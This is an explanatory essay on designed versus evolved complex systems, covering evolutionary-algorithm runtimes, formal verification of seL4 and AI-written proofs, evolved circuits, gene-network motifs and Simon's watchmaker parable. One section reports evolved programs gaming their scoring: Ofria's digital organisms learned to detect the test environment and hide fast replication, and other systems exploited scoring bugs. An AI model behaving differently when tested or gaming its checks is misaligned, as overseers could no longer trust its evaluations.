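# Designed and evolved complex systems: predictability, reuse, brittleness and the building of advanced AI

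## Two ways to build a complex system: design and evolution

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to work out from the individual parts. Examples include living cells, operating systems, power grids and large neural networks. There are two broad ways to build one. In *explicit design*, a builder starts from a specification and combines parts whose behaviour they already understand. In *evolutionary search*, a process repeatedly varies existing candidates and uses a test to choose which to keep. Builders of artificial intelligence have drawn on both methods, and a common view is that the choice between them largely determines the finished system's properties. On this view, design produces predictable systems with reusable parts, but these systems break easily and can handle only simple problems, while evolution produces sturdier and far more intricate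 systems that nobody understands.

The plainest difference between the two methods is that design requires knowledge of how parts produce the whole. *Evolutionary Mechanics* (Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues, 2011) describes engineering as the assembly of elements that work in specific ways towards a predictable purpose. The classic procedure divides a complicated problem into smaller, largely independent ones. An engineer who knows how each sub-system behaves and interacts with its neighbours can then predict how the assembled machine will behave before it is switched on. The paper adds that practice follows this procedure only loosely, because many real systems have long histories, conflicting goals and scattered decision-makers, and cannot be neatly divided. Pure design is therefore an ideal that actual projects approach to different degrees.

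Evolutionary search needs much less than design does. It requires variation, so that candidates differ; inheritance, so that offspring keep most of what worked in their parents; and a test, which works even if nobody knows why a candidate passes.

A *fitness function* is the measure a search uses to keep or discard candidates, usually a rule that gives each one a score. A *fitness landscape* is a map of every possible candidate in which neighbours are one change apart and height represents the score, so that searching for better candidates amounts to walking uphill. A *genetic algorithm* is a program that keeps a population of candidates, recombines and mutates them, and lets the better scorers breed. *Gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, also moves over a landscape in small steps. It calculates which direction most reduces the network's error and adjusts all the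 weights (the numerical strengths of the connections) in that direction, whereas a genetic algorithm tries changes at random.

### A target of 100 bits

Suppose the goal is to find one particular string of 100 ones and zeros. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a machine that guessed a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Now take about the simplest evolutionary program there is, which specialists call the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm because it has one parent and one child:

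1. Start with a random string and score it.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/100.
3. Score the copy. If it scores no worse than the parent, it replaces the parent; otherwise the parent stays.
4. Go back to step 2.

Let the score be the number of correct bits. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short argument for how long this takes. The chance that a mutation flips one given wrong bit and leaves the other 99 alone is (1/100) × (99/100)^99, or about 0.0037, which is very close to 1/(100e), with e ≈ 2.718. If s bits are still wrong, fixing any of them is progress, so the chance of progress is at least s/(100e) and the average wait is at most about 100e/s trials. That is about five trials with 50 bits wrong, a typical start, and about 270 with one bit wrong. The waits add up to 100e × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), and the sum in parentheses grows like a natural logarithm.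 For n bits the total is roughly e × n × ln n, or about 1,250 trials for 100 bits.

That figure is only the leading term. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) also derive the smaller terms in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, which lower the average for 100 bits to about 1,070 trials. A quarter of those trials are spent correcting the last wrong bit. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018) point out in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* that about 37% of trials are wasted on exact copies of the parent, which a sensible implementation would not score. They also note that the result holds for any target string.

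Search time can be measured by counting trials because scoring a candidate is usually the slowest step, as *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains. *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life* reports that searching is orders of magnitude more expensive in a laboratory than in a computer. Each candidate in a laboratory may be a molecule that somebody has to synthesise and test.

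Knowledge of a problem can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to solve it. An engineer who knows the target can write it down in one step. One who knows only that the score is a plain count can flip the bits one at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. This takes at most 101 scorings, a tenth of what the evolutionary program needs. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr concede that a tailored method is typically much more powerful than a general-purpose search when the problem can be analyzed mathematically.

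The evolutionary program is fast because its score rewards partly correct strings. If the complete string scored one and every other string scored zero, each wrong child would tie with its wrong parent, and the program would accept it and drift at random. Computer scientists call this a needle-in-a-haystack function. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that a failed probe gives no clue to where the needle lies, and that if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, no search method has an advantage over another. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) reports from earlier work that the (1+1) program takes about 1.58 × 2^n trials on this function. For 100 bits that is 2 × 10^30, slightly worse than blind guessing. The factor 1.58 is 1/(1 − 0.37), as expected if the only difference from blind guessing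 is that about 37% of children are identical to their parents.

The search takes even longer if the score counts wrong bits, except that the fully correct string scores highest. The program then climbs to the string with every bit wrong, and from there it has to flip all 100 bits at once, which has a probability of 1 in 10^200. Doerr cites "trap" functions like this, on which the expected time grows like n^n, and Hwang and colleagues remark that a plain search through all 2^n strings would be quicker on such functions. Evolutionary search beats guessing only where strings closer to the correct one tend to score better than those further away.

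The example is artificial in that somebody must already know the target to count the matching bits. In useful applications, the test doesn't require knowing the answer. In *Engineering is evolution*, Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024) give the example of a promoter, the stretch of DNA that starts the reading of a gene. A bioengineer can attach candidate promoters to a gene for a fluorescent protein and pick out the cells that glow as desired, without knowing in advance which sequence is best. There are on the order of 10^60 possible promoters, far too many to find the best one by guessing. Yet about one in ten random sequences of 100 DNA letters shows *some* promoter activity, so anyone who needs only that can expect to find it in about ten random guesses. How hard a search is therefore depends on what counts as passing the test as well as on the number of possibilities.

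### Jurvetson's claims and Jacob's tinkerer

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, fitted the common view of the two methods onto a single page in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). He asked how anyone would build a really complex system, such as an artificial intelligence that exceeded human intelligence, and argued that design and evolution are "divergent paths". His essay runs several claims together which can be true or false independently:

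- Designed systems are predictable, and their makers control them.
- The sub-systems of a designed system are easy to understand, and engineers can therefore reuse them in other contexts.
- Designed systems tend to break easily.
- Designed systems have so far conquered only simple problems.
- Evolved systems can reach a complexity that exceeds anything they came from.
- Evolved systems are robust and resilient, and well adapted to their environment.
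- Evolved systems suffer from "subsystem inscrutability": people may understand the process that made the system without understanding how its inner parts work.
- The two methods do not combine easily.

Jurvetson gives little support for most of these claims. He illustrates the simplicity of what design has achieved by observing that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome, but this compares lengths and leaves open how to measure complexity. He supports the claim about evolution's reach by citing living things as the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce complexity beyond its antecedents. He gives no example of the brittleness of designed systems.

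Jurvetson discusses inscrutability most fully. The computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved a program that sorted numbers well but whose code was a mystery. Jurvetson adds that taking it apart would have taught little about evolved artefacts in general. He cites Stephen Wolfram's theory of computational equivalence, which suggests that no formula can shortcut such a process and that the only way to learn the result is to run it. He argues that inscrutability leads to a further disadvantage. Because an evolved system is a black box defined by its interfaces, nobody can divide it into sub-systems without serious reverse engineering, or move a sub-system from one evolved system to another. This argument assumes that people must understand parts to reuse them, and it would fail if they could move evolved parts without understanding them.

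The claim about simple problems is qualified by "so far" and describes the record up to 2006, while the other claims are presented as following from the nature of the two methods. Jurvetson did not regard the divergence between the methods as final. He called integrating them a grand engineering challenge and left its outcome open.

The contrast is much older than the essay. Its best-known modern form comes from *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), in which the French geneticist François Jacob objected to biologists' habit of likening natural selection to an engineer. An engineer works to a plan, foresees the product, and has materials and machines made for the task. A good engineer's product comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Natural selection does none of this, and Jacob wrote that if one must have a comparison, it works like a tinkerer, who has no definite product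 in mind and uses whatever is lying around, such as string or old cardboard.

Jacob's anatomical example is the lung. Freshwater fish living in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface there was an advantage, and the oesophagus formed pouches that eventually became lungs. His molecular example is gene duplication. When a gene exists in two copies, one is free to accumulate mutations and perhaps acquire a new function. "To create is to recombine," Jacob concluded. He also expected different tinkerers to arrive at different answers to the same problem. For example, the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates work almost identically, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates.

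Jacob and Jurvetson agree about how evolution works but differ sharply about its results. Jurvetson found them robust, while Jacob emphasized their imperfections. Jacob cited an estimate that half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, many because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes, even though selection had been refining the reproductive mechanism for millions of years. He compared the human brain, with its new cortex laid over much older structures, to a jet engine fitted to an old horse cart. Jacob's image of evolution as a tinkerer therefore supports the idea that evolution builds from old parts without foresight more strongly than the idea that its products are sturdy.

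*Selection, Tinkering, and Emergence in Complex Networks*, by Solé, Ferrer-Cancho and colleagues, disputes the engineer's side of the comparison. It argues that engineers also tinker once a circuit passes a certain size, because reusing an existing circuit is easier than designing a large new one from scratch. Conflicting constraints also keep them from the best solution, so they too end up searching a rugged landscape. Engineers may be able to foresee everything and avoid compromise only on small projects.

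### The process, the product and the cases in between

"Designed" and "evolved" describe how a system came about, which does not automatically determine its robustness, complexity or modular structure. In the 100-bit example, an engineer and a thousand rounds of mutation produce the same string, so no one could tell from the string which process made it. Antoni Gaudí, working before computers, found the shapes for his buildings by hanging weights on ropes and letting gravity settle them. According to *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, the results are virtually identical to those that architects calculated many years later. Some problems evidently have a few good solutions that both design and evolution tend to reach. Finding out whether evolved systems are sturdier than designed ones therefore requires testing them, since their history alone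 cannot settle the question.

Whether a system is understood depends on the people around it. A designer has to understand the parts beforehand, whereas someone who evolves a system may understand it only later, or never. A designed system may also outlive everyone who knew how it worked.

A process can have a purpose without being design, as animal breeding shows. A breeder knows what he wants, such as a faster horse or a woollier sheep, and chooses the parents accordingly, but he does not specify the genes, and for most of history could not have done so. The variation and inheritance come from the animals, and he only selects among them. By the definitions used here, this is evolutionary search with the aim built into the selection. Castle and colleagues similarly observe that natural selection has no long-term goal, but that a bioengineer using directed evolution, the laboratory version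 of breeding, can introduce one indirectly by controlling how candidates vary and which survive.

Castle and colleagues go further and argue that all design is evolutionary, because engineers also produce variants, test them, keep the best and repeat. They plot every method on a single chart by the number of variants tested at once and the number of cycles. Random trial and error is in the far corner, with astronomical numbers of both. Conventional design is near the origin. An imaginary "oracle" that knows everything is at the origin itself, since it needs only one variant and one cycle, like the engineer who writes down the 100 bits.

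The chart usefully corrects the idea that design and evolution are entirely separate, and its description of engineering as repeated cycles is surely accurate. But the distinction remains. According to the paper, methods near the chart's origin work because they draw on prior knowledge of the problem, and design is defined here by knowledge of how parts produce the whole. Design and evolution are therefore two ends of a scale, with most real projects somewhere in the middle.

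A project can also be closer to design at one level and closer to evolution at another. Abbott remarked in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering* (2006) that engineers often build a new version of a system from scratch, which evolution can never do because each of its steps has to be a slight variation on something that already existed. But the engineers' knowledge of how to build such systems accumulates from one version to the next, so it evolves even though each machine is designed.

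Thousands of programmers have revised the Linux operating system since 1991, and its developers have argued publicly about whether it was designed or evolved. In a mailing-list thread headed "Coding style - a non-issue", Linux's originator, Linus Torvalds (2001), told kernel developers never to think they could design something better than what comes from "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". Victor Yodaiken, another developer, replied that Linux was what it was because of design and that it had had an overall architecture. Torvalds answered that design means knowing beforehand what you are going to write.

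That is close to the definition of design used here, and it allows both men to be partly right. A programmer who submits a change normally understands the code it touches and has a reason to expect an improvement, so each change is a small piece of design rather than a random mutation. But no one specified the system that exists ten years later. It resulted from a long series of changes, each made to the existing code and kept if it proved useful. The exchange is testimony from two insiders, and it cannot show how much of the system's quality came from foresight and how much from selection. Training a neural network divides the work differently, with people choosing the architecture and gradient descent setting the weights.

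## Predictability: knowing what a system will do and why

Jurvetson's list begins with the claim that designed systems are predictable. This can mean that people can foresee what the building process will produce, foresee how the finished product will behave, or explain how its parts produce that behaviour. Any of these can be true without the others.

In the 100-bit search, anyone who knows the target can predict the final string and roughly how long the search will take, but not the order in which the bits will become correct. Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on headaches for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. By contrast, a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, is well understood but hard to predict. Its equations of motion take only a few lines, but a tiny error in measuring its starting position soon ruins any forecast of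 where it will be.

A designer who works from well-understood parts should in principle know what the system will do and why. Software shows that this is hard in practice, but that people can make substantial progress towards it.

### Proving how a program will behave

Programmers usually check a program by running it on examples. This can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because there are almost always more possible inputs than anyone can try. *Formal verification* replaces the examples with a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input. It has three ingredients:

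- a *specification*, which states precisely what the program must do
- a *model of the machine*, which defines mathematically what each instruction does
- a *machine-checked proof* that the program, running on that model, always meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker goes through every step.

Writing a good specification is harder than it looks. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, a file compression program, is that compressing any data shorter than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy this too, so the specification also needs clauses about the compressed format.

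The classic large example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It has unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error in it can crash the whole system. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they verified 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, and a more detailed one that added the data structures and algorithms. They then proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract one allows everything the detailed one does. This relation, called *refinement*, lets an engineer reason about the short abstract specification and apply the conclusions to the C code.

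Most of the work went into *invariants*, statements that are true before and after every operation of the kernel. One is that every reference the kernel might follow points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants. If an invariant holds when the system starts, and every operation preserves it, then it holds after any sequence of operations, however long, even if an attacker chose them. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions are correct.

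The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues spent nine of the 20 on tools and libraries, and expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six. They also designed the kernel to be easier to reason about. For example, it runs with interrupts mostly switched off, because it is much harder to prove things about a program that other code can interrupt at any moment. When they later added a feature that made up less than 5% of the code, it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and required about a person-year of new proof work.

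Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware works as described, that the compiler translates the C code correctly, and that the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code are sound. If any of these assumptions is false, the kernel may not behave as proved. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. Klein and colleagues also concede that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is easier for people to check because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

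Most projects cannot devote 20 person-years to verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many other programs use. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on enormous numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes, and turned them into theorems about all inputs.

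Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs apply to a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. The guarantee is much weaker than the one for seL4, because a library that returned a wrong answer without crashing would pass unless the test checked the answer.

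The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are about 900 times as long in total as the seL4 proof. Nobody is going to read them, but the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone doing so. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

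People still have to read the part that the checker does not verify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say the bottleneck is now specification and modelling, because proofs have become easy to produce.

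*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of such a guarantee on lean-zip, a program that ten AI agents had written along with its proofs. A Claude agent attacked the program after the proofs and documentation had been removed to hide that the code was verified. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the runtime system of Lean, the language used for both the program and its proofs. Every Lean proof assumes that this runtime is correct.

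Formal verification can make a program's behaviour extremely predictable, within stated limits, without explaining how the program works. It doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, so an evolved program could also be verified if somebody could specify what it should do and a prover could find the proof. Proponents of provably safe AI hope the same is true of AI systems. Programs for some tasks can't be verified this way because nobody can write the specification. For example, there is no accepted mathematical definition of a picture of a cat.

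### Evolved networks and circuits

Jurvetson's example of an inscrutable evolved system was Danny Hillis's sorting program. Hillis's 1990 paper, *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, is about sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a short list that would sort any 16 numbers. The shortest known network, which Milton Green designed in 1969, used 60 comparisons.

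Hillis started each candidate network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks shared, and evolved the rest. The best result had 65 comparisons. He then evolved the test cases too, scoring them by how often they made the networks fail, so the tests became harder as the networks improved. This brought the best network down to 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

We can know exactly what such a network will do. Mathematicians have proved that a network which sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers. For 16 positions there are 2^16 = 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones, which a computer can check in a moment. Each comparison is also easy to follow. But we may still lack an explanation, shorter than the list of comparisons, of why these comparisons in this order sort the numbers.

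Hillis did report such a gap in his book *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998). He wrote that he had carefully examined the instructions of sorting programs he had evolved, and had no simpler explanation of them than the instructions themselves. So Jurvetson was right that the code was a mystery to Hillis, but wrong to suggest that Hillis had not taken the time to study it. Still, Hillis's failure to find a simpler explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

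In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved circuits to tell a high-pitched signal from a lower one, using a reconfigurable chip, whose internal connections software can change. He ran each candidate on the physical chip and scored only its output. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that a perfect solution appeared after 5,000 generations. It worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements with no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse. These elements seemed to influence the main circuit through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

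Designers of digital circuits treat each component as a switch that is either on or off, and they build circuits so that heat, stray fields and in-between voltages make no difference. They can therefore predict a circuit's behavior from its diagram. Thompson's search was not bound by this convention, because any physical effect that improved the output also improved the score. As a result, the diagram of his circuit left out part of the mechanism and the information an engineer would need to predict how the circuit would behave on a second chip.

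### Surprises that researchers could explain

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robots. The cases below are typical.

| Task | What evolved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Move fast over simulated ground | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults | Falling converted height into speed, which was all the score measured |
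| Repair a faulty sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list | The tests counted an empty list as being in order |
| Learn which items are poisonous | Neural networks with almost no connections that still scored highly | Food and poison always alternated, so the networks could reverse their last response |
| Stop an aircraft gently on a carrier | Nearly perfect scores almost at once | Enormous forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero |
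| Follow a trail without being able to sense its end | A digital organism that stopped exactly at the end | It counted its steps |
| Drive a two-wheeled robot to a light | Spinning paths in place of the expected direct approach | Many more settings produced spinning, which also tolerated differences between robots |

The researchers in these cases never foresaw what the search would produce, but they explained every result afterwards, sometimes just by watching a video of it. Most of the explanations fit in a sentence. This is weak evidence against the idea that evolved systems are inherently inscrutable. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and a result that nobody ever understood doesn't make a good story, so the collection can't show how common such results are.

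Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other conditions. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms, self-copying programs that compete for computer time, without letting them evolve faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then rose. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they met them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to act randomly, performing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment.

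Several of the surprises in the collection came from software that people had designed. The aircraft simulator contained an arithmetic error that its author did not know about. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved player found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb without limit. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of this bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

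The makers of designed software can explain how each part is meant to work, but thorough checking shows that they did not foresee everything the whole would do. Use of seL4 in several student projects, along with work on a second version for other processors, had turned up 16 defects in its C code. The proof then exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors in the 123 libraries, which had been through years of automated testing, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

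### The argument from irreducibility

Jurvetson had a theoretical reason for expecting evolved systems to remain opaque, which he took from Stephen Wolfram. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Some processes have no shortcut. The only way to learn their outcome is to carry out every step, even if the rule for each step is simple. Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*.
2. Evolution is such a process. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, so that no theory can outrun them.
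3. People can therefore learn what evolution will produce only by letting it run.
4. The products of evolution therefore have no short explanation, and understanding one of them would teach little about others.

Some processes have no general shortcut for predicting what they will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Lehman and colleagues use similar results to explain why algorithms can surprise the people who write them. But much can still be known about particular programs. For example, Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the seL4 kernel finishes.

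The claim that evolution is irreducible is more doubtful. Wolfram's principle is a conjecture, and it can't hold for all evolutionary processes, because a page of algebra is enough to predict the result and average duration of the 100-bit search. Even where the details are unpredictable, broader features may be predictable.

The best evidence on this from living organisms comes from Richard Lenski, who in 1988 founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor and has since kept them evolving separately under identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster and have larger cells than the ancestor. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted a simple curve to the first 20,000 generations of improvement. The curve accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000, but it could not predict which mutations would produce the improvement.

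Only one population began to feed on citrate, a substance in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. This happened after about 31,500 generations. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so Blount, Borland and Lenski could restart evolution from different points. They reported in 2008 that trillions of cells from the ancestor and from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate-eaters, while later samples sometimes did. The population had evidently acquired an earlier mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve.

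How rare the event was also depended on the conditions. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained dozens of such mutants, some within about a dozen generations. How repeatable evolution is depends on the feature and on how strongly the environment selects for it.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from the process to its product. An evolved system may be easy to explain once it exists, even if nobody could have foreseen it without running the search. The trail-following organism with its step counter surprised its makers, but its mechanism can be stated in four words. A simple mechanism can also behave unpredictably. In Rule 30, Wolfram's own favourite example, each new cell in a row of black and white cells depends on three old ones. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern it generates looks random. Designers of random-number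 generators deliberately combine simple mechanisms with unpredictable output.

### Small circuits in bacteria

We therefore have to take evolved products apart to find out whether they have short explanations. The biologist Uri Alon has done this for the networks that control genes. Cells switch many of their genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors, which are themselves the products of genes. *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors and about 4,500 kinds of protein. A mutation can easily create or destroy a link between a transcription factor and a gene, so one might expect the network to be connected at random.

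In his textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, Alon tests this on a map of the *E. coli* network with 424 nodes, each a gene or a group of genes that the cell reads together, and 519 links. He looks for *network motifs*, which are small patterns of links that occur much more often than in random networks of the same size. The simplest is a gene that regulates itself. If the links were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of ending where it began, so the network would contain about 1.2 of these loops (519/424). The real network contains 40, and in 34 of them the gene's product represses its own production.

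Self-repression may be useful because it lets a gene respond faster. If a cell makes a protein at a constant rate and loses it only by dilution as the cell grows, the protein takes a full cell generation to reach half its final level. A gene that represses itself can start production at a much higher rate and cut it off at the level the cell needs. If the initial rate would lead to ten times that level without repression, the protein reaches half the needed level in about 7% of a generation. Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon built such a circuit in *E. coli* in 2002 and confirmed that it responds faster.

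Another motif is the *feed-forward loop*, in which gene X activates gene Y, and both together control gene Z. The *E. coli* network has 42 of these loops, while a random network of the same size would have about two. In a common version, Z switches on only when the products of both X and Y are present. When a signal activates X, Z stays off until enough of Y's product has built up, so a brief signal never switches Z on. When a long signal ends, Z switches off at once. Alon's group measured the expected delay in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose.

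Although these circuits evolved and were not designed to be understood, a student can learn each one in an afternoon. Learning one also helps the student understand others, because the same few patterns recur in the gene networks of other organisms and even in networks of nerve cells. Jurvetson expected that reverse engineering would not provide this kind of general insight. These findings have also encouraged researchers who look for understandable circuits inside trained neural networks.

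There are two good objections to taking this as the general rule. First, a textbook describes the mechanisms that biologists have managed to work out, and the map of links may be biased in the same direction, because tangled connections are harder to detect than simple ones. Second, the circuits share parts and act on one another, so understanding each of them separately may not be enough to predict what they do together. Alon's results establish that evolved systems can contain many parts with short explanations, but nobody has yet explained a whole bacterium this way.

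## Modularity and reuse of parts

Jurvetson conflates modularity with reuse when he argues that designed sub-systems are reusable and evolved ones are not. A *module* is a part with dense internal connections, few connections to the rest of the system, and its own function. *Reuse* means using the same part in more than one place or system.

Modularity and reuse can occur separately. The human heart is a module, but each body contains only one. Heavy reuse can even make a system less modular. Hundreds of programs may share a routine that formats dates, and a change to it that suits one program can break the rest.

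Researchers usually measure modularity with a number called Q. A program sorts the nodes of a network into groups, calculates the share of links that lie inside the groups, and subtracts the share expected if the links were random. It searches for the grouping that gives the highest result. For example, a network might have two groups of equal size, with nine links inside each and two between them. Then 90% of the links lie inside the groups, compared with 50% for random links, so Q is 0.4. Q depends only on how the nodes are linked, so a separate test is needed to show that each group has its own function.

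### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the classic argument for expecting modules in complex systems, whether designed or evolved. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds parts one at a time to a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger sub-assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

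Suppose the phone rings during one step in 100. Let S(k) be the average number of steps it takes to put k parts together. The watchmaker must first assemble k − 1 parts and then add one more, which works 99% of the time. If it fails, he starts again from nothing. On average he needs 1/0.99 tries, so

S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1) / 0.99, with S(0) = 0.

The solution is S(k) = (0.99^(−k) − 1) / 0.01. For Tempus, with k = 1,000, this gives 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111, so he works 1,973 times as fast. These figures come from *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), teaching notes for an MIT course.

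Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He multiplied three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes, and Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against five). Simon calculated each ratio correctly, but Saltzer explains that loss per interruption was the wrong thing to compare. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts finish without interruption, so the comparison should use the average length of all attempts, which is 100 steps for Tempus and 9.6 for Hora. Replacing 20 with this ratio of about 10.5 lowers the estimate to 1,973.

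Simon warned readers not to take his number seriously, and thought that his assumptions probably understated the advantage of sub-assemblies by a large factor. The number is also very sensitive to how often the phone rings. At one call per 1,000 steps, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116. If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 steps against 1,110, because Hora spends extra steps joining his sub-assemblies. The extra steps that modules require are worthwhile only where unfinished work is likely to be lost. Tempus and Hora are equally fast at roughly one call per 5,000 steps.

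Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution. An interruption represents parts drifting apart before they have formed anything stable, and the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms lie along the way. This requires no foresight, because a stable form lasts until something builds on it. Saltzer reads the paper as a claim about which complex systems survive, not as advice to start with a hierarchy. He notes that computer file systems and network names began as flat lists and became hierarchical later. He adds that a designer who starts with a hierarchy may have trouble finding the right one among thousands that look equally plausible.

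The parable supports modularity but is irrelevant to reuse, because the calculation would give the same result if Hora's 111 assemblies were all different. The parable also assumes that a watch can be divided into stable groups of ten.

### Why simulated evolution loses modules

Simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modules, although it should if Simon is right. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that simulations almost always end in tangled solutions, even when they start from a modular one. Tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score better. There are so many possible mutations linking two modules that at least one of these mutations nearly always raises the score a little, and the search keeps it.

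A small calculation from the same paper shows how a tangled solution can score better than a modular one. A system has two inputs and two outputs, with a connection of adjustable strength from each input to each output. The goal is for inputs of 1 and 1 to produce outputs of 1 and 1. The modular solution connects each input only to its own output, with strength 1. The tangled solution uses all four connections at strength ½, so each output is half of one input plus half of the other. Both give the right answer, but the model penalizes each connection by the square of its strength. The total penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for the modular solution and 4 × (½)² = 1 for the tangled one. With this goal alone, the search settles on the tangled solution.

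A second goal is for inputs of 1 and −1 to produce outputs of 1 and −1. The tangled solution fails here, because half of 1 plus half of −1 is zero. If a and b are the strengths of the two connections to the first output, the first goal requires a + b = 1 and the second requires a − b = 1. Only the modular solution, a = 1 and b = 0, satisfies both. A system that alternates between the two goals moves towards this solution, but it drifts back to the tangled one if the goal stops changing.

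### Goals that change but share sub-problems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had already found this effect in simulations in 2005. They evolved logic circuits out of NAND gates, which can be combined to build any logical function. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* w differs from z. The other replaced "and" with "or", so both goals contained the same two comparisons. When the goal stayed the same, evolution typically produced compact, tangled circuits, such as one with ten gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it typically produced slightly larger circuits with three modules. In one 11-gate circuit, two modules made the comparisons and the third combined the results. Only a few connections changed when the goal switched.

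Changing the goal also made evolution faster, especially on hard problems. The speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution took with a constant goal, so a problem that took 100 times as long had a speedup about 25 times as large.

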